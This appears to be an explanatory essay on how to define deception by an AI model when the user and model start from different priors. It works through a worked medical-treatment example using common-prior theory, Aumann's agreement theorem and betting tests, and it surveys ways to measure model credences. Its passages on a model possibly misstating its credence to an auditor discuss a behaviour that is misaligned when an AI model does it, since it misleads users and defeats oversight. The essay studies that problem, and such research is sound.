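# Defining AI deception when people and models do not share a common prior

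## Priors, beliefs about beliefs, and a worked example

Deception ordinarily means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Researchers who study deception by AI models want a definition precise enough to test a system against, and they often build it from probabilities. A speaker (usually the model) sends a message that changes how confident a listener (usually the user) is in some claim, and the definition specifies which changes count as deceptive. Such formal work often assumes that the speaker and listener started from the same probabilities and have since learned different things. A person and an AI model may have started from different probabilities, and it is then unclear which definitions can still be used to judge whether a message is deceptive.

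A user is deciding whether to have a medical treatment. The user is fairly sure it works, and the model is fairly sure it does not. The model has seen a positive trial result that the user has not seen. It reports the result truthfully, expecting it to make the user more confident, and it does. The result also made the model more confident, but the model started so low that it still thinks the treatment is more likely to fail than to work.

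The model made no false statement and the user drew no faulty inference, but the model expected its message to push the user further into what the model regards as a mistake. Whether this could be deception depends on whose probabilities we use to judge it. Under the *truth standard*, we check whether the message moved the listener towards or away from the actual state of the world, so the answer depends on whether the treatment works. The *speaker standard* uses the speaker's own level of confidence as the reference point instead, and the message moved the user away from it. The *listener standard* compares the listener's new belief with what the listener would have concluded, from their own starting point, had they seen the speaker's evidence, and the report fully meets this standard.

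Published definitions differ on whether to compare the listener's belief with the speaker's belief or with the truth, and a single work can use both. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), requires the listener's belief to differ from the speaker's, but does not require it to be false. For longer interactions, the criterion is instead whether the listener's beliefs keep diverging from the ground truth.

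### Lying, misleading and their neighbours

English has several words for what the model might be doing. To lie is to say something one believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. To mislead is to cause a false belief, intentionally or not, and to deceive is to do so intentionally. To persuade, in the sense that contrasts with these, is to change someone's mind by offering reasons or evidence that bear on the question. To manipulate is to influence someone by means other than rational persuasion, such as trickery or pressure, that fall short of coercion. The meaning of manipulation is the least settled. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places it among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and holds that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it.

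A person can lie without deceiving anyone, and can deceive someone without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the case of Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in Sartre's story *The Wall*, who tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards catch him there. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied, although his statement was true and he deceived nobody about the comrade's whereabouts. In the opposite case, Mary is dating John, who asks if she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived him without lying.

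So the model's report could be deceptive even though it is true. But Mary's answer deceives John because he infers something from it that she knows is false. The user infers only what a positive trial supports, given their prior, and the model believes but does not know that the treatment fails.

Some philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the target comes to hold a faulty belief, emotion or reason, but they disagree about what makes it faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Claudia Mills and Robert Noggle go by what the influencer regards as faulty, while Jason Hanna requires an objective fault. Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. Mills and Noggle's view resembles the speaker standard, and Hanna's resembles the truth standard. The two standards can give different results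 when a user and model start with very different priors.

### Credences and Bayes' rule

A *state* is one of the ways the world might be on the matter in question. In this example there are two states, one in which the treatment works and one in which it does not. A *credence* is the probability someone gives to a claim, so a person who is 80% confident has a credence of 0.8. A *prior* is someone's credence before taking in a given piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is their credence afterwards, so the posterior after one trial is the prior for the next.

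Let the user's prior that the treatment works be 0.8 and the model's be 0.2. (Whether a language model has credences at all is a separate question. The example stipulates them.)

A *likelihood* is the probability of a piece of evidence if a given state holds. The trial comes out positive with probability 0.75 if the treatment works and 0.25 if it does not, and the user and model agree on both figures. The 0.75 is the chance of a positive result given a working treatment. It is easy to confuse this with the posterior, which is the chance of a working treatment given a positive result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses American mortality in 2000 to show how much two such numbers can differ. About 57% of the people who died that year were aged 75 or over, while about 8% of people aged 75 or over died.

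Bayes' rule connects the two, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1 and a credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive trial that is 0.75/0.25, or 3. For a negative trial it is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. A positive result therefore raises the user's odds from 4 to 12, a credence of 12/13, and the model's odds from 1/4 to 3/4, a credence of 3/7. A negative result lowers the user's odds to 4/3 and the model's to 1/12.

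| | Prior | After a positive trial | After a negative trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's credence that it works | 0.8 | 0.923 | 0.571 |
| Model's credence that it works | 0.2 | 0.429 | 0.077 |
| User's odds divided by model's odds | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The bottom row stays the same because the evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. Agreeing on likelihoods therefore doesn't remove the original disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that any remaining dispute about what a result signifies is then due to the priors. The user's and model's credences are still far apart after one trial, but after five positive trials in a row, each independent of the others, the user would be at 0.999 and the model at 0.984, which for most purposes is agreement.

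Bayesians disagree about whether either party was wrong to choose its prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, meaning roughly one whose probabilities fit together properly, so they would accept both 0.8 and 0.2. Objective Bayesians also want priors to be free of bias, which for many of them means spreading credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Someone who started at 0.5 would end at 0.75 or 0.25 and agree with neither party.

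In medicine there is usually some reason to depart from an even split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a doctor who weighs each possible diagnosis by how common the disorder is in the most relevant group of patients. But a user and a model can disagree about which group is most relevant. If the user compares a drug with similar drugs, most of which worked, and the model compares it with all candidate drugs for the condition, most of which failed, each can defend a very different prior, and Bayes' rule does not determine which one to use.

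### What the user does

Deception matters partly because people act on their beliefs, so the example also needs a choice. Taking the treatment has a value of 1 if it works and −2 if it does not, and declining has a value of 0. For a person with credence *p* that the treatment works, the expected value of taking it is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, which is above zero when *p* is above 2/3.

With a credence of 0.8, the user would take the treatment without a trial. A positive result strengthens that decision, and a negative one reverses it by lowering the credence to 0.571. In the user's place, the model would decline in all three situations. It would accept only after two positive trials, which would raise its credence to 0.692. After one positive trial, the expected value of the user taking the treatment is about 0.77 under the user's beliefs and about −0.71 under the model's. They have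 the same evidence and consider the same payoffs, but they disagree about whether taking the treatment would be sensible or harmful.

With these figures the three standards give definite answers about the truthful report of a positive trial:

- By the listener standard there is nothing to object to, since 0.923 is exactly where the user would have ended up by reading the trial themselves.
- By the speaker standard the report did damage: the user was 0.371 away from the model's credence of 0.429 before the message and 0.494 away after it.
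- By the truth standard it helped if the treatment works and hurt if it does not, and neither party knows which.

Now suppose the model had shared the user's prior of 0.8. The positive trial would have raised its credence to 0.923, and its report would have raised the user's to 0.923 as well. The speaker standard and the listener standard would then have had the same target. A definition that assumes a shared prior can therefore fail to specify which standard it uses without anyone noticing, at least when the listener has no evidence that the speaker lacks.

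### Types and belief hierarchies

So far we have considered the user's and the model's beliefs about the treatment. They also have beliefs about each other, and a message can deceive by relying on those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a joke in which Trofim asks Pavel on a train where he is going, and Pavel says Pinsk. Trofim calls Pavel a liar for saying Pinsk to make him think Minsk, when Trofim knows that Pavel really is going to Pinsk. If Trofim had been a little less clever, Pavel could have deceived him with the truth, by relying on what Trofim believed about Pavel's honesty.

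A *belief hierarchy* arranges an agent's beliefs in layers. First-order beliefs are about the state. Second-order beliefs are about the state and the other agent's first-order beliefs, third-order beliefs add the other agent's second-order beliefs, and so on without end. The layers must be consistent with each other, a requirement game theorists call coherence. *Data as Commodity* (2025) explains that whatever a second-order belief implies about the state must match the first-order belief.

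In 1967–68, John Harsanyi found a way to represent infinitely many layers of belief without writing them down one at a time, while working on games whose players lack information about one another. He gave each player a *type*, a complete description of that player's beliefs, including beliefs about the other players' types. A *type space* is a model containing all the types under consideration. The definition is circular, since each type refers to other types, but this is harmless because one can list the types, attach a probability distribution to each, and then derive as many layers as needed.

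The treatment example needs three types. The model has one type that has seen a positive trial and another that has seen a negative trial. The user has a single type, because the user has seen nothing. Suppose each side knows the other's prior. The user's beliefs then cover four combinations of state and model type:

| User's probability that… | Model saw a positive trial | Model saw a negative trial |
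|---|---|---|
| the treatment works | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| the treatment does not work | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Each entry is the user's prior for the state times the likelihood of the result in that state. For example, 0.60 is 0.8 × 0.75. The model's positive type assigns probability 0.429 to the treatment working, and its negative type assigns 0.077. Both are certain which type the user is.

The user's first-order belief is the sum of the top row, 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.8. The column sums give the user's second-order belief about the model: probability 0.65 that the model's credence is 0.429, and 0.35 that it is 0.077. At second order, the model is certain that the user's credence is 0.8, and at third order it is certain that the user assigns those 0.65 and 0.35 probabilities to the model's credence.

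The four-way table contains information that its row and column totals do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) makes a similar point about games. To judge whether an opponent will act rationally, a player needs to know which choices go with which beliefs, not just a separate list of each. The user can likewise use the table to interpret the model's opinion. Suppose the model reports only its credence, 0.429, without mentioning a trial. The user can infer that the trial was positive and raises their own credence to 0.60/0.65, or 0.923, even though the model is much less confident than they are.

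That inference is correct, but it depends on the user knowing that the model began at 0.2. A user who wrongly thought the model shared the 0.8 prior would expect to hear 0.923 or 0.571, so a report of 0.429 would match no type the user considered possible. If the user then interpreted the report as the nearest expected figure, 0.571, they would mistake good news for bad news.

Once both know the trial result, the user, with a credence of 0.923, and the model, with a credence of 0.429, are in *open disagreement*. Each knows the other's credence, and the difference does not come from different information.

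### A common prior

Each type in a type space has its own beliefs. A *common prior* is a single probability distribution over states and types together, from which every agent's beliefs follow by updating on that agent's private information. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) uses the phrase "consistency of beliefs" for the existence of such a distribution. A type space may lack a common prior even if every agent is a sound Bayesian. In a finite model, each player's beliefs can always be generated from some prior, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but the prior may differ between players.

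The treatment example has no common prior. The user has no private information, so a common prior would have to be the user's four-way table. Updating that table on a positive trial gives a probability of 0.923, but the model's positive type assigns 0.429.

There is also a behavioural test, based on bets that every party would accept, which *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) traces to work by Stephen Morris in the 1990s. The user and the model fail this test. If they were offered an even-money bet on whether the treatment works, the user would bet that it does and the model would bet that it doesn't, whatever the trial's result, and each would expect to win money from the other.

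## The common prior assumption and the signs that it fails

The user and the model would both accept the even-money bet, which is a sign that they have no common prior. In a finite type space, agents lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet that all of them expect to profit from, whatever each has learned. Economists mostly assume that a common prior exists.

### The consistency condition

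Let a *world* be a state together with a type for each agent. The treatment example has four worlds, one for each entry in the user's table. Write P_i(S′ | S) for the probability that agent i gives to world S′ when the actual world is S. A distribution p over worlds is a common prior if, for every agent i and every world S′,

p(S′) = sum over all S of P_i(S′ | S) × p(S)

The condition holds for one agent if the average of that agent's beliefs across worlds, weighting each world by p, equals p. The same p has to work for every agent. Any agent who updated from p by Bayes' rule satisfies this, because an agent's possible posteriors, weighted by the chance of reaching each, average to the prior.

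*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet, 1996) describes the common prior condition using random jumps between worlds. The first world is drawn from a distribution p, and agent i's jump leads to a second world, drawn with the probabilities that the agent assigns in the first. If p is a prior for that agent, each world has the same probability before and after the jump. A common prior is a distribution that every agent's jumps leave unchanged.

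Since the user has no private information, p would have to be the user's own table, which puts 0.60 on the world where the treatment works and the trial was positive. The model gives that world probability 3/7 after a positive trial and 0 after a negative one. Since p gives positive trials a total probability of 0.65, the model's average is 3/7 × 0.65, or 0.279, and the condition fails because this is not 0.60. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) reduces the search for a common prior to a system of equations in this way, and here the equations have no solution.

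The condition places no limit on how likely the model originally thought a positive trial was. Suppose the model and the user had agreed that credence in the treatment should be 0.923 after a positive trial and 0.571 after a negative one, but the model had given a positive trial a probability of only 0.35. Its original credence in the treatment would have been 0.69 rather than 0.8, yet the user's table would satisfy the condition for both of them. For this reason Harsanyi wrote of "consistent" priors, and Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, recalls using the same term in his early work. The name "common prior assumption", which became standard later, is slightly misleading because the condition concerns agents' beliefs after they receive their private information.

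Definitions of a common prior also differ in how they treat worlds with zero probability. Some type spaces split into separate parts, and the agents in each part are certain that they are in it. On a weak definition, a common prior for one part counts as a common prior for the whole space, even if the agents disagree in every other part. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) therefore introduces a *universal* common prior, which gives every part positive probability. The treatment example has only one part, so the difference does not matter there.

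### Harsanyi's use of the assumption

Harsanyi needed the assumption to analyse games whose players do not know each other's payoffs or beliefs. With a common prior, a theorist can add an imaginary player, Nature, who draws everyone's types from the common distribution at the start. Each real player then learns only their own type. Hédoin (2016) explains in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that this turns a game of incomplete information into one of imperfect information, where the players know the rules but not every earlier move. Theorists have since built games without a common prior, but the assumption remains the usual starting point.

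Harsanyi also defended the common prior assumption as a claim about rationality. In his view, which game theorists call the Harsanyi doctrine, people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If the doctrine is right, the user's 0.8 and the model's 0.2 must come from different information or from a mistake.

### Agreeing to disagree

A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

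To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the user's credence in the treatment is q₁ and the model's is q₂. Let P be the set of worlds that one of them considers possible, or thinks the other might consider possible, and so on. The user's information divides P into cells, each containing worlds that the user cannot tell apart. The user's credence must be q₁ in every cell, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. So in every cell, a share q₁ of the prior probability lies on worlds where the treatment works, and the share in P as a whole must also be q₁. The model's information divides P into different cells, and the same reasoning gives a share of q₂. Both shares are for the same set under the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

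The theorem can also be used to test for a common prior. If the trial result is public, the open disagreement between the user and the model is enough to show that they don't have one.

Two people with a common prior can disagree about a claim even when each knows the other's credence. Aumann gives an example with four worlds, a, b, c and d, that both people initially consider equally likely, and a claim that is true in a and d. One person can tell only whether the world is in the pair a, b or the pair c, d. The other can tell only whether it is d. If the actual world is a, the first person's credence is 1/2, the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's credence. They can disagree despite their common prior because their credences are not common knowledge. The second person thinks the world might be c, and in c the first person would not know whether the second's credence was 1/3 or 1.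 An investigator who asked both people for their own credence and the other's would find a disagreement that both knew about, and would be wrong to infer different priors from it.

People with a common prior can remove such a disagreement by talking. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with the same uniform prior over a coin's bias, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and the other tails, so their credences that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each works out what the other saw and moves to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, since a credence of 2/3 could come from one head or from three heads and a tail. By Aumann's theorem, they will keep revising until they agree, and others have developed this idea into protocols for reaching agreement.

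With different priors, the conversation can end without agreement. After hearing the model's estimate of 0.429, the user moves to 0.923, and the model learns nothing new from that figure. Neither has anything more to tell the other about the treatment, and their estimates still differ by 0.494.

Aumann doubted that actual disagreements show whether people share a common prior. People who respect each other's opinions often disagree openly about probabilities. This could be because their priors differ, or because they suspect each other of systematic errors in working out posteriors. A user who hears 0.429 from an AI model might likewise attribute it to bad reasoning, in which case the disagreement alone does not show that the user and the model have different priors.

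### The betting test

Bets provide a more complete test. In a trade, people agree to pay each other amounts that depend on the state of the world, and the payouts never exceed what the participants put in. Morris calls a trade *acceptable* if every type of every agent expects at least to break even and some type expects to gain. With finitely many types, a common prior exists if and only if no acceptable trade exists. Morris proved this in his 1991 thesis. He says that Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle had implicitly shown it the year before, and that Yossi Feinberg later discovered it independently.

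In the treatment example, suppose the user bets 1 that the treatment works and the model bets 1 that it does not.

| | Credence that it works | Expected gain from the bet |
|---|---|---|
| User, who has not seen the trial | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Model before the trial | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Model after a positive trial | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| Model after a negative trial | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Before the trial, each expects to gain 0.6, even though one can win only what the other loses. After the trial, the model still expects to gain, whichever result it saw. Each side would still expect a profit after paying a fee of 0.1, so a bookmaker could take both bets and be certain of making 0.2.

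Under a common prior, the two sides cannot both expect to gain. Their gains always sum to zero, so their expected gains under a single distribution also sum to zero.

The converse is harder to prove. Morris describes a geometric argument by Samet. Each agent has a set of possible priors, which contains all the mixtures of that agent's types, and a common prior is a point in every agent's set. In the treatment example, the user's set is a single point and the model's is the line segment between the beliefs of its positive and negative types. The point is not on the segment, so a flat boundary can separate them, and any such boundary corresponds to a bet. For the even-money bet, the user's expected winnings are 0.6 at the user's point and between −0.846 and −0.143 along the model's segment.

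*Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) derives Aumann's theorem as the special case of two people betting on a single event. More complicated bets can reveal differences that the theorem misses, as shown by an example from the economist Faruk Gul, which Bonanno and Nehring work through in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (1996). The example has two people, here called Ann and Bob. Ann knows whether it is raining, and Bob does not. Bob's credence in rain is either 0.4 or 0.5, and Ann thinks these are equally likely whether or not it is raining. All of this is common knowledge.

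Ann's and Bob's probabilities are both common knowledge only for trivial events, so they do not disagree in the way that Aumann's theorem excludes. But they have no common prior. Ann believes that whatever distinguishes a Bob with a credence of 0.4 in rain from a Bob with a credence of 0.5 is unrelated to rain, so under a common prior it could not have changed his credence.

Bonanno and Nehring find a quantity on which the two openly disagree:

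| | Bob's credence is 0.4 | Bob's credence is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 0 | 0.22 |
| It is not raining | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Ann's expected value for this quantity is 0.11 in every world, and Bob's is 0.12. If Ann charged Bob 0.115 for a contract that pays this quantity, each would expect to gain 0.005. Comparing their credences claim by claim would not reveal this.

The theorem assumes that people care only about expected money, so a user who refuses to bet against a model may simply dislike risk. Feinberg also studied when the result holds for infinite type spaces and when it fails, and Hellman and Pintér have since extended the notion of an acceptable bet to those spaces.

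### Expectations of expectations

Samet's other test uses the agents' expectations about each other's answers instead of payments. One agent gives the expected value of a quantity that depends on the state of the world. A second agent says what they expect the first agent's answer to be, the first says what they expect the second's answer to be, and so on. Samet proved that the answers converge to a number that is common knowledge. If the type space has only one part, a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, this number is the same whatever order the agents answer in. The number is then the quantity's expected value under the common prior.

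In the treatment example, let the quantity be 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it does not. If we start with the user, the first answer is 0.8. The model is certain of that answer, so its expectation is also 0.8, as is every later answer. If we start with the model, the first answer is 0.429 or 0.077, depending on the trial. The user assigns these answers probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, so the user expects the model's answer to be 0.305, and all later answers are the same. The two orders give different limits, so there is no common prior. If the model had shared the user's prior, its first answer would have been 0.923 or 0.571, the user would have expected 0.8, and both orders would have given 0.8.

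An investigator could ask a real user some of these questions. But a user who mistakenly believed that the model shared their prior would also expect the model's answer to be 0.8, so the user's answers would not reveal the difference.

### What an auditor can observe

An auditor examining a conversation may be able to learn what the user believes, what the user thinks the model believes, and perhaps what the user thinks the model thinks the user believes. Common knowledge has infinitely many such levels. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that knowing finitely many of them can almost never rule out a common prior.

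The theorem applies to models with finitely many worlds in which the agents' priors have the same *support*, meaning that the agents give positive probability to the same worlds. For any finite number of levels N, there is then another finite model, with a common prior, that contains a world where everyone's beliefs and knowledge match the original at every level up to N. If the supports differ, the agents' beliefs and knowledge at some finite level rule out a common prior. *Finite order implications of common priors in infinite models* (Lipman, 2010) shows that countably infinite models require an additional condition on the tails of the distributions. Roughly, the agents' probabilities must shrink towards zero at the same rate.

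Lipman's method is to replace different priors with different private information. It can be applied to the treatment example before the trial, when the user is at 0.8 and the model at 0.2, to match two levels of belief. Make 16 numbered copies of the world where the treatment works and 16 of the world where it fails, and give all 32 the same prior probability. The user learns which of the following groups the actual copy belongs to:

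- Working copies 1 to 4 and failing copy 1
- Working copies 5 to 8 and failing copy 2
- Working copies 9 to 12 and failing copy 3
- Working copies 13 to 16 and failing copy 4
- Failing copies 5 to 16

In each of the first four groups the user's credence is 4/5, or 0.8. The model's groups are the same with "working" and "failing" swapped, so in four of them its credence is 0.2. If the actual copy is number 1 of either kind, the user's credence is 0.8, the model's is 0.2, and each is certain of the other's credence, as in the original example. But now they have a common prior, under which the treatment is 50% likely to work, and they differ only because they have learned different things.

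The beliefs first differ from the original at the third level, where the user now thinks there is a 60% chance that the model gives 80% probability to the user being certain that the treatment fails. With 64 copies of each world, the beliefs would match through three levels, and each further level would require four times as many copies.

An auditor who observes only a few levels of belief cannot prove that the user and the model have different priors, unless one of them rules out something that the other considers possible. In Lipman's example, one agent is certain that a value is low and also certain that the other agent assigns zero probability to its being low, which no common prior could produce.

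The auditor could instead argue that the disagreement is common knowledge because it happened in the open. Aumann remarks that if two people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, the posteriors become common knowledge. A transcript in which the user and the model both state their credences might qualify. But an auditor investigating deception can hardly assume that the user trusts the model, or that the model's stated credence is its real one.

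We could also dismiss the alternative model as far-fetched. In the 32-copy version, the user had a 3/8 chance of learning something that would have made them certain the treatment fails, and nothing in the original story corresponds to this. That seems a good reason to prefer different priors as an explanation, but it requires knowing what information the user could have received.

Even a close match in beliefs does not guarantee similar behaviour. Lipman describes an asset that its owner expects to be worth 4/3 and a potential buyer expects to be worth 5/3. With different priors, it can be common knowledge that both would gain from a sale at 3/2. In the matching model with a common prior, they know this only up to level N. Lipman warns that people may act very differently in the two cases.

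### The dispute over the assumption

Hellman, who disputes the argument, notes that economists often defend common priors on the practical ground that "anything is possible" without them, since a theorist could explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable priors. Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), asks why economists accept personal utilities but are reluctant to accept personal probabilities. Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. A theorist who may choose any utilities can also explain a great deal, so the practical argument does not justify treating probabilities differently.

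Financial markets provide some evidence against the assumption. If traders had a common prior, an offer to sell would reveal information to the buyer, and under the usual theorems purely speculative trade would not occur. A lot of it does occur, but *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* lists other possible reasons for this, including attitudes to risk, limited rationality and a lack of common knowledge.

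Gul, in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), questions whether the common prior assumption is meaningful. He is responding to Aumann's 1987 claim that a certain kind of equilibrium in games follows from a Bayesian view of the world. The prior might describe what the players believed at an actual earlier time, before they received their private information, but Bayesianism gives no reason why those beliefs should have been the same. Alternatively, the model might be only a way of writing down the players' current belief hierarchies. In that case there was no earlier stage, the worlds other than the actual one are a notational device, and it is unclear what someone who accepts a common prior is accepting.

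Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. According to Hédoin, Aumann proved that a common prior exists if people with the same information have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the first condition is close to the common prior assumption, so the proof will persuade only those who already accept that assumption. Aumann also wrote that there was "no evidence or even argument" that people could have different priors and have common knowledge that they do. Hédoin finds this surprising and points to betting on sport.

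Bonanno and Nehring offer a better answer to Gul. They show that two people have a common prior (in a weak sense that allows it to give the actual world zero probability) exactly when they don't openly disagree on any aspect of their beliefs. These aspects include expected values, such as the 0.11 and 0.12 in the rain example. The assumption can therefore be understood through current beliefs, without an earlier stage, which matters because a user and a model may never have had the same information. But the result only explains what a common prior amounts to and gives no reason to expect one.

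### One rational credence or several

Harsanyi's argument for a common prior depends on *uniqueness*, the view that any body of evidence makes exactly one credence rational. According to *permissivism*, some bodies of evidence allow more than one. Harsanyi thought that criteria such as simplicity, or treating possibilities equally when there is no reason to favour any of them, could determine the rational prior. Hédoin replies that these criteria are least convincing for events that depend on other people. The right credence about what Bob will do depends on Bob's beliefs, so Ann should rely on Harsanyi's criteria only if she expects Bob to use them too.

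Defenders of uniqueness can argue that rational belief should depend on the evidence and not on arbitrary facts about the believer. If 0.8 and 0.2 were both rational on the same evidence, it seems that the user could switch from one to the other without learning anything and be no less rational. It can also seem that something is wrong with the user's and the model's beliefs, because the bookmaker is certain to make 0.2 from them. A permissivist can answer that rational people need not be free to switch whenever they like, and that neither party accepted a sure loss. Each made a bet that was favourable according to their own probabilities, and only the two together are sure to lose.

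Permissivists can also point out that there is no generally accepted rule for choosing priors, or for deciding which drugs to compare a new one with. This makes uniqueness hard to apply but does not refute it, because there could be a single rational prior even if nobody can say what it is.

That possibility limits how far uniqueness can justify the assumptions of Aumann's theorem. Two rational people with the same evidence would have the same credence, but they might not know which prior was the rational one, or that the other person was using it. Aumann's proof assumes that their shared prior is common knowledge. Actual users and models may also be irrational, so uniqueness would not guarantee that they share a prior.

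Uniqueness would, however, also let us judge a message by whether it moves the user closer to the rational credence. Suppose the only rational prior in the treatment example is 0.5, which a positive trial raises to 0.75. The model's truthful report raised the user's credence from 0.8 to 0.923, so the user went from 0.05 away from the rational credence to 0.173 away, despite updating correctly on the report. A permissivist who considers the user's prior reasonable would see no error in the 0.923.

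## Whether a language model has a prior that can differ from its user's

In the treatment example, the model's credence of 0.2 is an assumption. With a real model, an investigator would have to find the credence. They could ask the model for a probability, or ask many times whether the treatment works and count the answers. They could also offer the model choices whose best option depends on how likely the treatment is to work, or examine the network's internal activity while it processes a sentence about the treatment.

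These methods can give different results even for an ideally rational model. A model with a credence of 0.2 might answer "no" every time, so counting its answers would suggest a credence of 0. Language models produce text by assigning a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), but the probability of "yes" may also be a poor measure of credence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that the probability of the first token need not match the answer the model would write, and that a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer.

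Some researchers avoid the question of what a model really believes. *BASIL* (2025) uses "belief" to mean only the probability that a model gives when asked. This definition is enough for studying how the stated probability changes with new evidence, but it is less useful for studying deception, because a deceptive model might also misstate its probability.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether one hidden number could explain both what models state and what they choose (*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026). They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case, 3 about how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. They then inferred the hidden number from one group of answers and used it to predict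 the other. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

Some of the decisions were the same choice described in different ways, such as a bet or a pair of penalties for two kinds of error. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when the choice was described as a bet, but GPT-5.6 Terra showed almost no such effect. So asking a strong model for its credence is a reasonable way to find it, at least when the model has no reason to misreport it.

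### Conditions for calling it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that a model's behaviour is enough to show what it believes. Economists find out what people believe by paying them for good forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the network with a *probe*, a small program that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true.

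They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of logic and probability, and rewording a sentence does not change it.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when deciding what to output.

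A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether it has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that scored over 80% on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Researchers can test whether a model uses a supposed belief by altering it inside the network and checking whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way.

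Herrmann and Levinstein argue, against sceptics, that a language model could have beliefs even if its goal is only to predict the next word, because forming beliefs may be a means of achieving that goal. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time.

The four conditions are hard to apply to the treatment. Nobody knows whether it works, so an investigator could not check a probe's accuracy on that question. They would have to validate the probe on settled facts and rely on uniformity to extend it to the treatment. The evidence for uniformity was weak when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, since models seemed to represent truth differently internally even for positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Models have since become much more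 capable, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that their behaviour now reveals more.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

The bookmaker in the previous section guaranteed a profit by betting with two people whose probabilities differed. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for one person whose own probabilities conflict. A model that assigned probability 0.3 to the treatment working and 0.8 to its failing should be willing to pay 1.10 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that together return exactly 1.

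In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of political, economic and other events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they usually found one in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models seem able to apply the laws of probability to answers in the same conversation, but they do not keep one consistent set of probabilities across conversations.

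Newer models do better on a related test. In the treatment example, the model gives a positive trial a probability of 0.35, which would take its credence to 0.429, and a negative trial a probability of 0.65, which would take it to 0.077. These must average to its present credence:

0.35 × 0.429 + 0.65 × 0.077 = 0.2

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the parts of such sums and for the total, each in a separate call. GPT-6.1 Sol's stated total differed from the total implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average gap equivalent to about nine points for a probability near 50%. Potash also reworded some questions to see which inconsistencies were only noise. Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro remained substantially inconsistent whatever the wording, so averaging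 repeated answers would not fix the problem.

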